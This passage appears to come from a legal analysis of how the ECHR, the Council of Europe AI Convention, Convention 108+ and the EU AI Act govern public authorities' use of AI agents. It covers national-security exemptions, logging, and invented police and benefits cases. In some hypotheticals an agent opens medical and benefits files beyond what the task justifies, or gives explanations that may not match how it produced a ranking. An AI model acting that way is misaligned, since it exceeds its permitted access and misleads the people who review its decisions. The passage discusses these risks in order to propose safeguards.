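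| Benefits | They cover money, family and often health | One named person at a time, on a written request |

The force should also build these limits into the permissions on the agent's account, which protect a file much better than an instruction not to open it.

The search for burglars has a legitimate aim, which is preventing crime. But the agent's search may also show that the seventh person on the list seems to be working while claiming unemployment benefit. If the police send this to the benefits office, they are reusing the data for another purpose and need a separate legal basis and justification for the transfer.

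**Necessity and proportionality.** The order in which the agent worked could decide the case. If it had first looked for vehicles that appeared near at least three of the warehouses, it might have had 31 to examine instead of 6,200, and perhaps no reason to open anyone's benefits file. In *Uzun v. Germany* (2010), the Court accepted satellite tracking of a suspect partly because investigators had tried less intrusive methods first and tracked him for a fairly short time.

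Opening the benefits files is the hardest step for the force to justify. The driver's file contains a medical assessment, and according to the European Court of Human Rights' data protection guide, police access to medical data cannot be routine. A series of murders might justify opening such files for a few people with a real link to the crimes, but it is hard to see how warehouse burglaries would justify opening 140 of them.

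The court would also examine the safeguards, in practice human review, logs and deletion. Before the police search a home, an officer should read the entries behind the agent's suggestion and write down, even in two or three sentences, why they justify the search. In *Akgün v. Turkey* (2021), a court had ordered a man's detention solely because an official document identified him as a user of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. The document gave no dates or frequency of use. The European Court found that this did not amount to reasonable suspicion and that Turkey had violated his right to liberty. A name on an agent's ranked list, without the facts behind it, seems to be no better a basis for suspicion.

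The log should contain the detective's instruction, every query, every record the agent opened, the model version, and the officer's decision. The force has to delete the agent's notes and summaries as well as the copied records, because a summary that links a person to a burglary is a new police record. It could delete the data on discarded drivers within days, and the twelve names when the investigation closes, unless it charges someone. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the United Kingdom lost after its police kept data on a peaceful protester without a definite maximum period.

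### Where an open-ended agent strains the test

Suppose the force's supplier replaces the model in June. Given the same instruction, the new version examines suspects' relatives and friends, which the old one never did. No statute has changed, so the force could argue that the law is as foreseeable as before. That argument is good if the published rules state whose records the agent may open, because the rules then bind every version, but poor if they only describe what the agent does or if the force relied on tests of the old model to show that its use was proportionate. The legality test covers how the authorities use a rule as well as its wording. In *Lia v. Malta* (2022), the authorities treated a "desirable" age limit for fertility treatment as mandatory while the Maltese courts seemed to regard it as flexible, and the Court found the interference unlawful. A force could reduce the risk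 by testing each new version on old cases and requiring fresh approval before officers use it.

The instruction to find "likely suspects" raises a harder problem, because the agent has to decide what makes someone suspicious. The law must indicate how much discretion the authorities have and how they may use it. The case law assumes that an official exercises this discretion. A statute can require an official to have reasonable suspicion about a particular person, but the agent opens the files before it has identified anyone to suspect.

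The United Kingdom lost *Gillan and Quinton* (2010) because of a similar gap. The police could stop and search people in designated areas without reasonable suspicion, so an officer could act on a hunch, and the person had almost no way to prove that the officer had misused the power. Letting software decide whom to stop would not fix this. The force would do better to choose the criteria itself, such as presence near three warehouses plus a recent burglary conviction, and have the agent apply them, though it would then lose some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

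The third difficulty is that a court may not be able to learn the agent's reasons. If the driver's lawyer asks why the agent ranked him fourth and not fortieth, the agent can produce an explanation, but this is new text and may not match whatever produced the ranking. *Ships Waste* partly helps the government here, because a court can decide for itself whether the police were justified in opening the benefits file without knowing the agent's reasons, as the Dutch courts did without knowing the prosecutor's. But those courts had a small set of transcripts and an obvious reason for sending them. If the ranking is the only link between the driver and the burglaries, a judge has little to assess afresh.

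### Could a logged agent be easier to review?

There is a serious case that agents would improve matters. Detectives have always followed hunches, and a detective who looks through a drawer of files may leave no record of which ones they read. The human prosecutor in *Ships Waste* had a legal duty to weigh the interests at stake, but recorded only two words and a signature. An agent can record each query and each file it opens, in order and with the time. Investigators can also run it again with one fact changed, such as the driver's name or neighbourhood, to see whether his position on the list changes, a controlled test that is impossible with a detective's decision.

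The British government, which intervened in *Ships Waste*, argued that an authority should keep a sufficient record of the basis for its decision for a court or supervisor to review later, but need not write a formal reasoned decision. A good log would largely meet that standard.

A rerun is informative, though, only if the force has kept the model version and a copy of the data from that day, and even then the agent may give a different answer. Keeping the copy also conflicts with the need to delete data quickly. The force could partly resolve this conflict by sealing the copy so that only a court or an independent inspector can open it. The police also hold the log, so the driver benefits only if he learns that an agent was involved and a court orders the force to disclose the log.

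Logs are also much better evidence of what an agent accessed than of its judgment. The driver could use a log to prove that the agent opened his medical assessment at 2:14 a.m., when only his van connected him to a burglary, and the police force would have to justify that access. To justify searching his home, the force would still need an officer who can state what the evidence against him was.

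## What the Council of Europe AI convention requires, and of whom

The AI Convention contains versions of the two safeguards that would help the delivery driver most, a log he can use and a fresh test of each new model. The ECHR mentions neither, so lawyers have to infer them from cases about older systems. But no state has ratified the AI Convention, and most of its duties are worded so that each government can decide how much to do.

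### Public authorities and private companies

Under Article 3(1) of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, each party "shall apply" the treaty to what public authorities and their contractors do with AI. For all other private activity, such as training a model for general sale, each party "shall address" the risks and impacts.

Each party must declare how it will deal with this other private activity. It can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, or it can take "other appropriate measures", which may be administrative or even voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. The Dutch government's treaty database lists three declarations so far. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, the European Union will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. By inference, Ukraine would have to apply the treaty in full to its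 ministry's use of the Diia.AI assistant, but could use administrative or voluntary measures for Google's development of the underlying Gemini model.

For someone with a complaint against a government, the convention's distinction between public and private actors matters less than it first appears, because it groups government contractors with public authorities. The distinction matters more if the fault lies in the model itself.

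The treaty can apply to pilots. It exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. The exemption probably would not cover a trial on real claimants' files, such as the trials in German municipalities, because it could interfere with the claimants' rights.

Article 33 creates a less noticed gap by letting federal states make a reservation under which the treaty fully binds only the central government. Where a matter belongs to the regions and the constitution does not oblige them to legislate, the central government must then tell them about the treaty, with a "favourable opinion", and encourage them to act. The United States, Canada and Switzerland, where regional or local forces do much of the policing, have signed the treaty. None has made the reservation, but each could still do so when it ratifies. The treaty also excludes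 national defence and lets parties leave out activities that protect national security.

### The duties and their qualifying words

Six articles contain most of what a government would have to do about an agent of its own.

| Article | Duty of the state | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep AI activities consistent with human rights obligations | Obligations "as enshrined in applicable international law and in its domestic law" |
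| 8 | Have transparency and oversight requirements in place | "Adequate" and "tailored to the specific contexts and risks" |
| 14 | Make remedies available for violations | "To the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" |
| 15 | Give affected people effective procedural safeguards | Only where a system "significantly impacts" their rights |
| 16 | Assess and reduce risks, and consider bans | Bans only for uses that the state itself "considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
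| 26 | Have an independent body oversee compliance | Obligations "as given effect by the Parties" |

Suppose the treaty is in force and a woman applies for housing benefit in a state that has ratified it. The city's agent reads her bank statements, treats monthly transfers from her sister as income, and drafts a refusal. A caseworker signs it. (The case is invented.)

The first paragraph of Article 14 gives her almost nothing new. It requires a remedy only where another rule already does, and if her state is bound by the ECHR, Article 13 of the ECHR is such a rule. The second paragraph is more useful because it requires the state to document systems that could significantly affect human rights, give people enough information to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed", and let them complain to an authority. That information could reveal the mistake over her sister's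 money, which may be all she needs to win.

However, according to the Council of Europe's report, each state decides what counts as a significant effect and what "substantially informed" means, as long as its reading is consistent with human rights law. The city could reply that its caseworker made the decision and the agent only prepared it. That argument would be weak if the caseworker signed the draft unchanged, but stronger if the caseworker had read the bank statements and written separate reasons.

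The convention may not ensure that the woman learns an agent was involved. Article 15 requires states to "seek to ensure" that people interacting with an AI system are told so, where this suits the context. The drafters had chatbots on government websites in mind, and accepted that police need not give notice where it would defeat the purpose of using the system. But the woman never interacted with the agent, which read her form after she had filled it in. She would have to rely on Article 14, under which the state passes information to affected people only "where appropriate and applicable".

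The explanatory report's comments on Article 15 fit AI agents well, although they don't mention them. Where a system takes or substantially informs a decision that affects human rights, the safeguards should include human review before or after the decision. Where appropriate, the system should also have built-in limits that it can't override, and the reviewer should have the competence, training and authority to do the job. A caseworker with four minutes per file and no power to reject the agent's draft would not meet that description. However, the explanatory report does not bind states, and Article 15 itself mentions neither human review nor built-in limits.

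The drafters accepted that even a system's designers often cannot trace how it reached a particular output, so transparency is a matter of degree. They suggested, among other things, listing the factors that the system takes into account. That would help less with an agent than with a fraud score, since the agent may weigh different factors in each file. The woman would probably learn more from a record of what the agent opened and wrote.

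### No new rights, and no need for a new law

Most of these duties are to "adopt or maintain measures". "Maintain" means that existing law may be enough. "Measures" is even looser, because according to paragraph 20 of the explanatory report, appropriate administrative measures, such as non-binding guidance and circulars, can satisfy any such duty. A ministry could therefore do much of what is required by sending its offices a circular on the use of agents.

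The same circular would do little to help the ministry defend itself under the ECHR if it stayed unpublished, as *Nuh Uzun* showed. Article 21 of the AI Convention preserves all existing human rights, so a government can't answer an ECHR complaint by showing that it followed the newer treaty.

Paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report disclaims any new human rights obligations, while its comments on Articles 14 and 15 refer to "specific new obligations". These statements seem to conflict, but they are compatible if the new obligations bind the state without giving individuals new rights. The state would have to keep records, but the woman would gain no personal right that she could sue on. Even in the Netherlands, where judges apply many treaty rights directly, a duty to "adopt or maintain measures" would probably be too open-ended for a judge to enforce on her behalf.

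Articles 15 and 26 impose firmer duties. Under Article 15 each party "shall ensure" that effective procedural safeguards are available, and under Article 26 it must set up or designate an independent and impartial oversight body with the necessary powers, expertise and resources. The drafters still allowed for oversight functions inside government bodies that assess or supervise AI, provided those functions are independent enough of the people they oversee. A data protection authority would easily qualify, but a government might also try to designate a unit in the ministry that bought the agent, which should not qualify.

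### Risk assessment and HUDERIA

Article 16, the part of the treaty closest to engineering practice, requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, and to document what they find. Where appropriate, these measures must also require testing before a system's first use and after significant modifications. The change of model in the burglary example would likely count as significant, so Article 16 supports a new test much more directly than the ECHR does.

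Article 16(4), the provision on bans, is weaker. It requires a state to assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium or some other measure for uses of AI that the state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters confirm that each state judges compatibility for itself. They would reserve bans for unacceptable risks and include a review procedure that allows a state to lift them. A government that wants an agent to rank suspects can decide that this is compatible with human rights, and it then has no further obligation under Article 16(4).

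The drafters wanted Article 16 to encourage a methodology with "concrete and objective criteria". The Council of Europe's answer is HUDERIA, short for human rights, democracy and rule of law impact assessment. The committee that had negotiated the treaty adopted the methodology in November 2024. It has four parts:

- **Context-based risk analysis.** The assessors look at where and how an authority will use the system, in order to decide whether it needs a fuller assessment at all.
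- **Stakeholder engagement.** They identify the people whom the system may affect and ask for their views.
- **Risk and impact assessment.** They rate each possible harm by its scale, its scope, how reversible it is and how likely it is.
- **Mitigation plan.** They decide how to prevent or reduce the harms, and how people can get redress for any that remain.

For the housing-benefit agent, the third part would take the most work. A wrong refusal is reversible if the city corrects it within a week, but not if the claimant has already lost her flat. The assessors would also have to consider scale, because an agent that misreads family transfers will misread them in every file it handles, whereas caseworkers tend to make different mistakes from one another. An assessment of an agent also has to cover the tools and databases it can reach as well as the model, or a later change in permissions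 will invalidate the assessment.

HUDERIA is guidance, and the treaty doesn't oblige anyone to use it. The treaty also doesn't require governments to publish the results. The drafters wrote only that documentation may include public reporting of adverse impacts "where appropriate". A city could carry out a thorough assessment, or skip the second part, without claimants hearing about it. Outsiders therefore have difficulty judging whether governments use the method, let alone whether it changes what they buy.

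### What happens if a state does nothing

Unlike the ECHR, the AI Convention has no court that individuals can apply to. Instead, representatives of the governments that have joined meet in a Conference of the Parties, where they discuss problems, exchange information and may make recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. These recommendations are not binding, although the drafters expected states to take them into account in good faith.

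Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about both public and private uses of AI. The Conference decides on the format under rules of procedure that it must adopt by consensus, so a single government can delay the rules by sustaining its objection. The Conference has no fixed timetable for meetings. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the treaty must seek to settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The treaty gives individuals no right to complain to an international body, and a state can leave on little more than three months' notice.

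Peer pressure of this kind can sometimes help. A government that has to describe the AI agents it uses for welfare to other governments may fix problems with them first, and journalists could use the reports if the Conference decides to publish them. The effect may depend largely on whether outside experts get a role. Under the Council of Europe's older framework convention on national minorities, a committee of independent experts examines each state's report. The AI Convention only allows the Conference to propose ways to "engage relevant expertise".

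### Who has joined

The European Union became the first to ratify the convention on 15 May 2026, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had given its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Albania's signature on 15 June brought the number of signatories to 21. In late October 2026, Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, a Dutch log of the treaty's status, still listed 21 signatories and one ratification, with Albania's signature as the latest change.

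The treaty is therefore not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. The EU isn't a member state, so it counts only towards the five. Four more signatories have to ratify, including at least three of the 15 member states that have signed individually, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Even a sudden rush of ratifications would take time to have any effect. If the fourth came on 10 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May 2027. The Conference would have until spring 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first national reports would be due in spring 2029, by which time governments will have replaced their AI agents several times.

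No signatory had ratified the treaty before May 2026. The United Kingdom and Norway have only signed it, and France hasn't signed in its own name. Some websites have wrongly reported that the treaty entered into force on 1 November 2025. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) gives that date and wrongly lists all three countries among the states that had ratified.

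The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, and the treaty database still lists it as a signatory and records no withdrawal. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He was not discussing the AI Convention, which hardly centralises anything, but ratification under this administration looks very unlikely.

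None of the 27 EU countries has signed the convention individually, but agreements that the EU concludes also bind its members within the EU's powers. The EU has decided to implement the convention exclusively through its AI Act and other EU law. The convention would therefore protect a benefit claimant in Cologne, if at all, only through EU rules that would exist without it.

### How the drafts lost their detail

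The treaty could have been much more specific. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, compared the final text with the negotiators' published drafts. The first, the Zero Draft of June 2022, covered both public and private actors. It gave each "AI subject", meaning a person affected by a system, concrete rights such as access to the relevant records and review by a human. It also sorted risks into levels, and the most serious could lead to a ban.

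The risk levels disappeared within months. By July 2023 the direct rules for companies and most of the concrete rights had gone too. The July draft still gave any person the right to know that they were dealing with an AI system, and provided for the option of dealing with a human instead where appropriate. The final Article 15 drops both and only requires parties to "seek to ensure" that people are notified.

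It is hard to establish who wanted each cut, because the negotiators discussed the difficult issues in confidential sessions. The committee's secretariat told Stoyanova in April 2025 that states' positions are not publicly accessible, which she notes is normal for Council of Europe treaties. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, concludes from interviews that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. American negotiators, who had no comprehensive federal AI law to guide them, favoured high-level principles and wanted the treaty to cover only public uses of AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them in seeking broad, flexible terms, especially on companies' duties.

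The Commission could give way with little loss, because EU countries would have to follow the stricter AI Act in any case and a vague treaty might attract more members. Campaign groups including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that without enforceable rights the treaty would be a declaration of principles with little binding force.

The negotiators gave up detail in exchange for wide membership, which so far looks like a bad trade, since no state has ratified the treaty two years after it opened for signature. Most commentary focuses on the loss of rules for companies. For people who deal with benefits offices and police forces, the loss of a right to human review was probably bigger, because that right would have applied to public authorities under any version of the treaty.

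### Could courts give it more force?

On its own, the treaty largely deserves the criticism that it is empty. Hoxtell expects the exemptions for national security and most private activity to limit its effectiveness. Stoyanova finds that Article 4 does little to settle how human rights law limits AI, but she also argues that abstract duties need not be weak. The EU's AI Act defines high-risk systems and then exempts some of them, for example those performing "preparatory" tasks, whereas the AI Convention's general duties cover every system within its definition and scope. She is right about Articles 4 and 8, but Articles 14 and 15, which matter most to an individual, have their own thresholds. A dispute over whether an agent "substantially informed" a decision would closely resemble a dispute over whether its work was preparatory.

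The better defence of the treaty is that judges will use it to interpret the ECHR. Stoyanova cites the legal scholar Jacques Ziller, who expects the Strasbourg Court to do this, and she notes that the Court routinely draws on other Council of Europe treaties. In *S. and Marper*, for example, it referred to the 1981 data protection convention when describing the safeguards national law should contain. The state concerned doesn't have to be a party to the other treaty. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), the Court relied partly on provisions of the European Social Charter that Turkey had not accepted, because they helped show common ground among European states.

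A claimant could make a similar argument about AI, citing the agreement among the convention's signatories as a reason to narrow the margin of appreciation. The 15 Council of Europe states that signed individually and the 27 that the EU represents make up 42 of the 46 states bound by the ECHR. The other four are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

Few of the provisions that the 42 agreed on in the AI Convention are specific enough to help a court interpret the ECHR. Some, such as Article 4, simply refer back to existing human rights law, so using them to interpret the ECHR would be circular. A court would also learn little from an agreement that oversight should be "adequate". The promising provisions are mainly the duty in Article 14 to give people enough information to contest a decision and the duty in Article 16 to test a system again after a significant change. A court could treat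 these duties as evidence of the safeguards that Article 8 of the ECHR requires when an AI agent reads someone's records.

This is still a prediction, because the Strasbourg Court has had little occasion to test it. A government would also reply, with some justification, that the drafters of the text it signed said it created no new human rights obligations, and that a court should not create them by interpretation. The claimant's best answer is that the ECHR already requires safeguards against arbitrary use of her bank statements, and that the AI Convention is evidence of what European governments think those safeguards should be.

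## Exemptions for national security, defence and emergencies

A government that uses an AI agent against terrorists or foreign spies can avoid or reduce its treaty duties in four ways. People often call all four "national security exemptions", although they have very different effects.

| Way out | Effect | What the government has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Takes an activity outside a treaty | That the activity belongs to the excluded field | AI Convention, Article 3(2) |
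| Limitation | Allows a justified interference with a right that still applies | A basis in law, a listed aim and necessity | ECHR, Article 8(2) |
| Derogation | Suspends some rights during an emergency | A grave emergency, and that it strictly requires the measure | ECHR, Article 15; ICCPR, Article 4 |
| Deference | Keeps the legal test but makes it easier to pass | A believable account of the threat | The wide margin of appreciation in security cases |

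Suppose an intelligence service has an AI agent read the bank records of everyone who sent money to a conflict zone, 40,000 people in all. If the service relies on a limitation to the right to privacy, it has to explain why it needed the records of 40,000 people rather than 400. If its government has derogated from that right, the government has to explain why the emergency strictly requires the search. A deferential court may accept the service's account of the threat with little proof, but it can still object to missing safeguards. Only an exclusion removes the need to justify the search, and only under the treaty that contains it. Neither the ECHR nor the ICCPR has an exclusion for national security.

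### Derogation in an emergency

Article 15 of the ECHR lets a state suspend some of its duties during a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation". The measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires and must be consistent with the state's other duties under international law. The state must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it has done and why. Article 4 of the ICCPR sets similar conditions. It also requires the government to proclaim the emergency officially and forbids measures that discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. Both treaties let a state suspend the right to privacy under these conditions.

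Derogations are not especially rare. Ten Council of Europe states derogated from the ECHR during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Ukraine included Article 8 when it derogated after Russia's invasion in 2022.

Courts tend to accept that an emergency exists and then examine the government's response. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, Britain derogated from the right to liberty to detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that there was an emergency, although no other European state had derogated over the same threat. It still found a violation, because Britain detained only foreigners when some of its own nationals were just as dangerous.

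These cases are about detention, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. After a series of bombings, a government might suspend Article 8 and let an agent search every bank account in the country for a month, if it could show that a narrower search would not be enough. It would still have to offer people an effective remedy, according to the Human Rights Committee's General Comment 29 (2001). Afterwards, the government could end the agent's access in minutes, but the profiles the agent wrote would be a harder problem, because they would remain and the government would need an ordinary legal basis for keeping them.

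### What the AI Convention leaves out

A state can use the exemptions in the AI Convention even when there is no emergency. Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The clause adds an "understanding" that the state conducts these activities consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for its democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes matters relating to national defence from the treaty.

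The security exemption is optional, so a state could choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. The defence exemption is automatic, so even if the United States ratified the treaty, it would not cover the network of AI agents that the Department of War has built for its commanders.

Paragraph 36 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report bases the defence exemption on the organisation's Statute, which excludes defence from its work, and adds that international law still applies to military uses of AI. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, by International Commission of Jurists lawyers Babická and Giacomin, objects that the Statute's exclusion concerns matters such as weapons and alliances. It argues that the organisation's human rights law does apply to defence, since the ECHR provides for derogation in wartime. This is right about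 the ECHR, but it shows only that the drafters could have covered defence, not that they had to.

Under paragraph 32, the national security exemption applies whoever carries out the activity, so it can cover a contractor, but "only if and insofar" as the activity relates to national security. A dual-use system, which has both security and other purposes, is still covered by the treaty to the extent that the state intends it for the other purposes. Regular law enforcement is also still covered, even when it concerns threats to public security, unless national security interests are "at stake".

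Those last words could weaken the rest of the paragraph. Whether an activity relates to protecting national security depends at least partly on its purpose, but a security interest can turn out to be at stake in an investigation that began for another reason, such as the theft of a van. Neither the treaty nor the explanatory report defines national security.

It is also unclear whether the "understanding" about human rights is a condition of the exemption. If it is, a state that uses an agent unlawfully loses the exemption and must meet all the treaty's duties for that use. The wording reads more like a reminder. The practical difference is probably small, because a court would usually have to find a violation of the ECHR or another treaty first, and by then the claimant would already have won.

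Pressure for the security exemption came largely from EU governments. According to Hoxtell, American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover national security, so that a state with a poor human rights record could not join without accepting limits on its security services. The European Commission had no mandate from EU governments to agree to this, because those governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the EU's AI Act. The Americans gave way, and campaign groups secured the reference to human rights law.

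### The AI Act's exemption

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a company. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower than the one in the AI Convention, which uses the words "related to". A supplier that sells the same agent to an intelligence service and a police force must meet the Act's requirements for it. However, under recital 24 in the Act's explanatory preamble, the intelligence service's own use remains excluded.

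The legal background is Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Stanford Law School's *The EU Space Act* (2026) quotes the same sentence in criticising a similar exemption in a proposed space law, because the exemption lets each government choose its own criteria for a threat. The Court of Justice of the EU, which sits in Luxembourg and is separate from the Strasbourg Court, has held that Article 4(2) does not put everything a government calls national security beyond the reach of EU law, although the article seems to do so when read alone.

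### Who decides what counts as national security

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice ruled on British, French and Belgian surveillance laws. *Privacy International* concerned a British power to order phone and internet companies to give the security agencies data about everyone's communications, such as who contacted whom and when. *La Quadrature du Net* was mainly about French and Belgian laws that made companies store such data. Several governments argued that Article 4(2) took these laws outside EU law. The Court disagreed, because the laws made private companies process personal data and EU law regulates that processing. Where a state intercepts communications itself without imposing duties on companies, the EU's rules on electronic communications do not apply, but the national constitution and the ECHR still do.

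In *Privacy International*, the Court then held that EU law did not allow the wholesale transfer of data. But in *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that a government facing a serious and genuine threat to national security, whether present or foreseeable, may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited period. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

The most relevant passage for AI agents concerns a French power to have software scan communications data for signs of terrorism. The Court allowed this only during such a threat. It required the software's criteria to be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and it required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities acted against anyone. An agent that chooses its own criteria would have difficulty meeting that standard, though applying it to records other than communications data is an inference.

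*La Quadrature du Net* also defined national security as covering the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including the prevention of activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. A threat to national security differs in nature and seriousness from the general, permanent risk of unrest or serious crime, which belongs to public security. Vogiatzoglou (2024) points out in *The AI Act National Security Exception* that EU law defines public security in very similar terms, and that developers who are still building a system cannot distinguish the two by how immediate a threat is.

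A government therefore decides first whether something is a matter of national security, and a court can check the decision if EU law applies. Two 2026 opinions by Advocates General, who advise the Court of Justice of the EU but do not bind it, take this approach. Advocate General Andrea Biondi considered Lithuanian rules that exclude some companies from public contracts, according to the Court's *Avocat général Biondi : l’exclusion des marchés publics* (2026). He thought that each state alone assesses its security needs and may let one body issue opinions that bind other offices, but that this body must assess each case individually and give reasons, and the company must be able to go to court. Advocate General Ćapeta took a similar view of Estonian rules on non-EU mobile network equipment, which she thought remained subject to strict proportionality review, according to Jones Day's *EU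 Court to Clarify EU Boundaries on National Security Measures* (2026).

Hungary's immigration system illustrates why people need to know the reasons for decisions about them. Matevžič (2026) writes in *Bukla (C-26/25)* that the security agencies' opinions on foreigners bind the immigration authority, although neither the authority nor the foreigner may know the classified reasons. The authority therefore can't assess whether an expulsion is proportionate. Judges can read the file, but the foreigner can't respond to it. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, which has spent seven years challenging this system. If an AI agent had confused the foreigner with someone of the same name, the foreigner could spot the mistake most easily but would never see it.

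Under the AI Convention, each party would decide what relates to its national security, and other governments could at most raise the matter at the Conference of the Parties.

Vogiatzoglou goes further and argues that the AI Act's exemption contradicts the 2020 rulings because it also covers private companies. This seems doubtful, since the Court held only that Article 4(2) does not by itself remove a law from the reach of EU rules that otherwise apply. That does not require the EU to regulate every security activity involving a company, and lawmakers are generally free to give a new law a narrow scope. Her other argument is stronger. The AI Act leaves data protection law in place, so EU rules can still apply if the security service's agent works on data that an internet provider or a police force collected.

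### How much the exemption costs

Critics of the AI Convention's security exemption include the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a campaign group, and the conference of non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe (CINGO). Their case rests on four premises:

1. The treaty requires safeguards that general human rights law doesn't clearly require, such as documentation, risk assessment and independent oversight.
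2. These safeguards matter most in security work.
3. The exemption removes them from the whole field, whether or not secrecy makes that necessary.
4. Existing human rights law does not replace them.

Defenders reject the fourth premise. They can argue that the treaty was never meant to create human rights, and that paragraph 32 confirms that security activities must still have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. A person whose privacy a security service violates can rely on the ECHR or the ICCPR as before.

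The first premise is mostly right, because security services would have little reason to want an exemption from a treaty that only repeated human rights law. But critics of the exemption also complain that the treaty's duties are vague, as ECNL does in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024). A state gains less from an exemption when the duties it escapes are vaguer.

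The search of 40,000 bank accounts makes the second premise easier to judge. Under the exemption, the AI Convention would not require the service to assess the risks before starting, retest the agent when the supplier changed the model, document the system for people who might contest its results, or submit to the treaty's oversight body. The ECHR would still require an accessible law, a necessary and proportionate search, and an effective remedy, and the ICCPR would still prohibit arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. But courts usually apply these tests only after someone has found out about the search and complained, whereas the duties removed by the exemption would have applied from the start.

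The loss is smaller where the Strasbourg Court already requires independent supervision, as it does for bulk interception. It is probably larger for an AI agent that analyses records a service already holds, because fewer judgments cover such analysis.

The critics have the better argument on the third premise. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, written before the treaty was final, proposed either leaving national security out of the text or mentioning it only as a ground for restrictions that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. Douwe Korff, an emeritus professor of international law, also argued for proportionate exemptions in a legal opinion for ECNL. Under such a clause, a state could refuse to tell suspects about an AI agent, since secrecy is a good reason not to notify them. It would still have to test the agent, because a service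 can do that and record the results without telling anyone outside.

Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the country. CINGO pointed out that states outside Europe could join the treaty without being parties to the ECHR. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel have all signed it. The ICCPR binds all four, but it has no court, and the United States denies that it applies to people abroad.

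Critics also fear that governments will apply the exemption too broadly. ECNL warned that systems the AI Act bans could be "recycled" for national security. There is still little evidence of this. Hungary criminalised taking part in Pride events and then used facial recognition against protesters, but it had not invoked the exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. The case shows that a government may not need the exemption to do something that looks unlawful, though Hungary could have tried to rely on it later.

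The best defence of the exemption is political, since the EU might have stayed out of the treaty without it. The Commission had no authority to accept a treaty that covered national security. The EU was the first party to ratify, and Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first state to do so on 28 October 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The treaty now needs three more ratifications to enter into force, at least two of them from member states of the Council of Europe.

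### A treaty that covers security with conditions

European governments had already agreed on a different approach in May 2018, when ministers meeting in Elsinore, Denmark, updated the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention. The 1981 version let a state exclude whole categories of files by declaration. The updated version, *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), usually written Convention 108+, removes that option and covers security and defence too.

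Article 11 lets states make national security exceptions to certain duties, including the duty to notify the people concerned. Each exception must have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. States can also limit the data protection authority's powers over security work, but that work must remain subject to independent and effective review. States cannot make exceptions to the Article 10 duty to examine the likely impact on people's rights before processing begins, though they may adapt it to the kind of processing. An intelligence service would therefore have to consider the effects of its AI agent in advance, which the AI Convention would not require.

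Article 9 adds two rights that matter when authorities use AI agents. A person has a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account. Because of the word "solely", this right does not apply when an official genuinely reviews an agent's proposal. A person also has a right to ask for the reasoning behind processing whose results the authorities apply to them, even when a human is involved. A state can restrict both rights for national security, but only by law and with justification.

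Convention 108+ needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Moldova became the 34th state to ratify it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026). The Council of Europe's treaty list for 1 to 9 November records no new ratification. Thirty-four ratifications are good evidence that states can accept conditions on security processing. The eight-year wait gives the AI Convention's defenders some support, but states may have delayed for reasons unrelated to security.

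### One agent for burglary and counter-terrorism

Suppose the police force that used an AI agent to look for warehouse burglars also lets its counter-terrorism unit use the agent under the same contract. During the burglary search, the agent finds that one van owner has bought 60 litres of hydrogen peroxide, a bleach that bombers have used to make explosives, and adds his name to the unit's list.

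If the AI Convention were in force there, it would cover the burglary search. The state could probably exempt the counter-terrorism search, and would no doubt cite the Court of Justice, which gives terrorism as an example of a threat to national security. But the exemption depends on the activity, not the department, so the unit could not claim it when helping colleagues look for a car thief.

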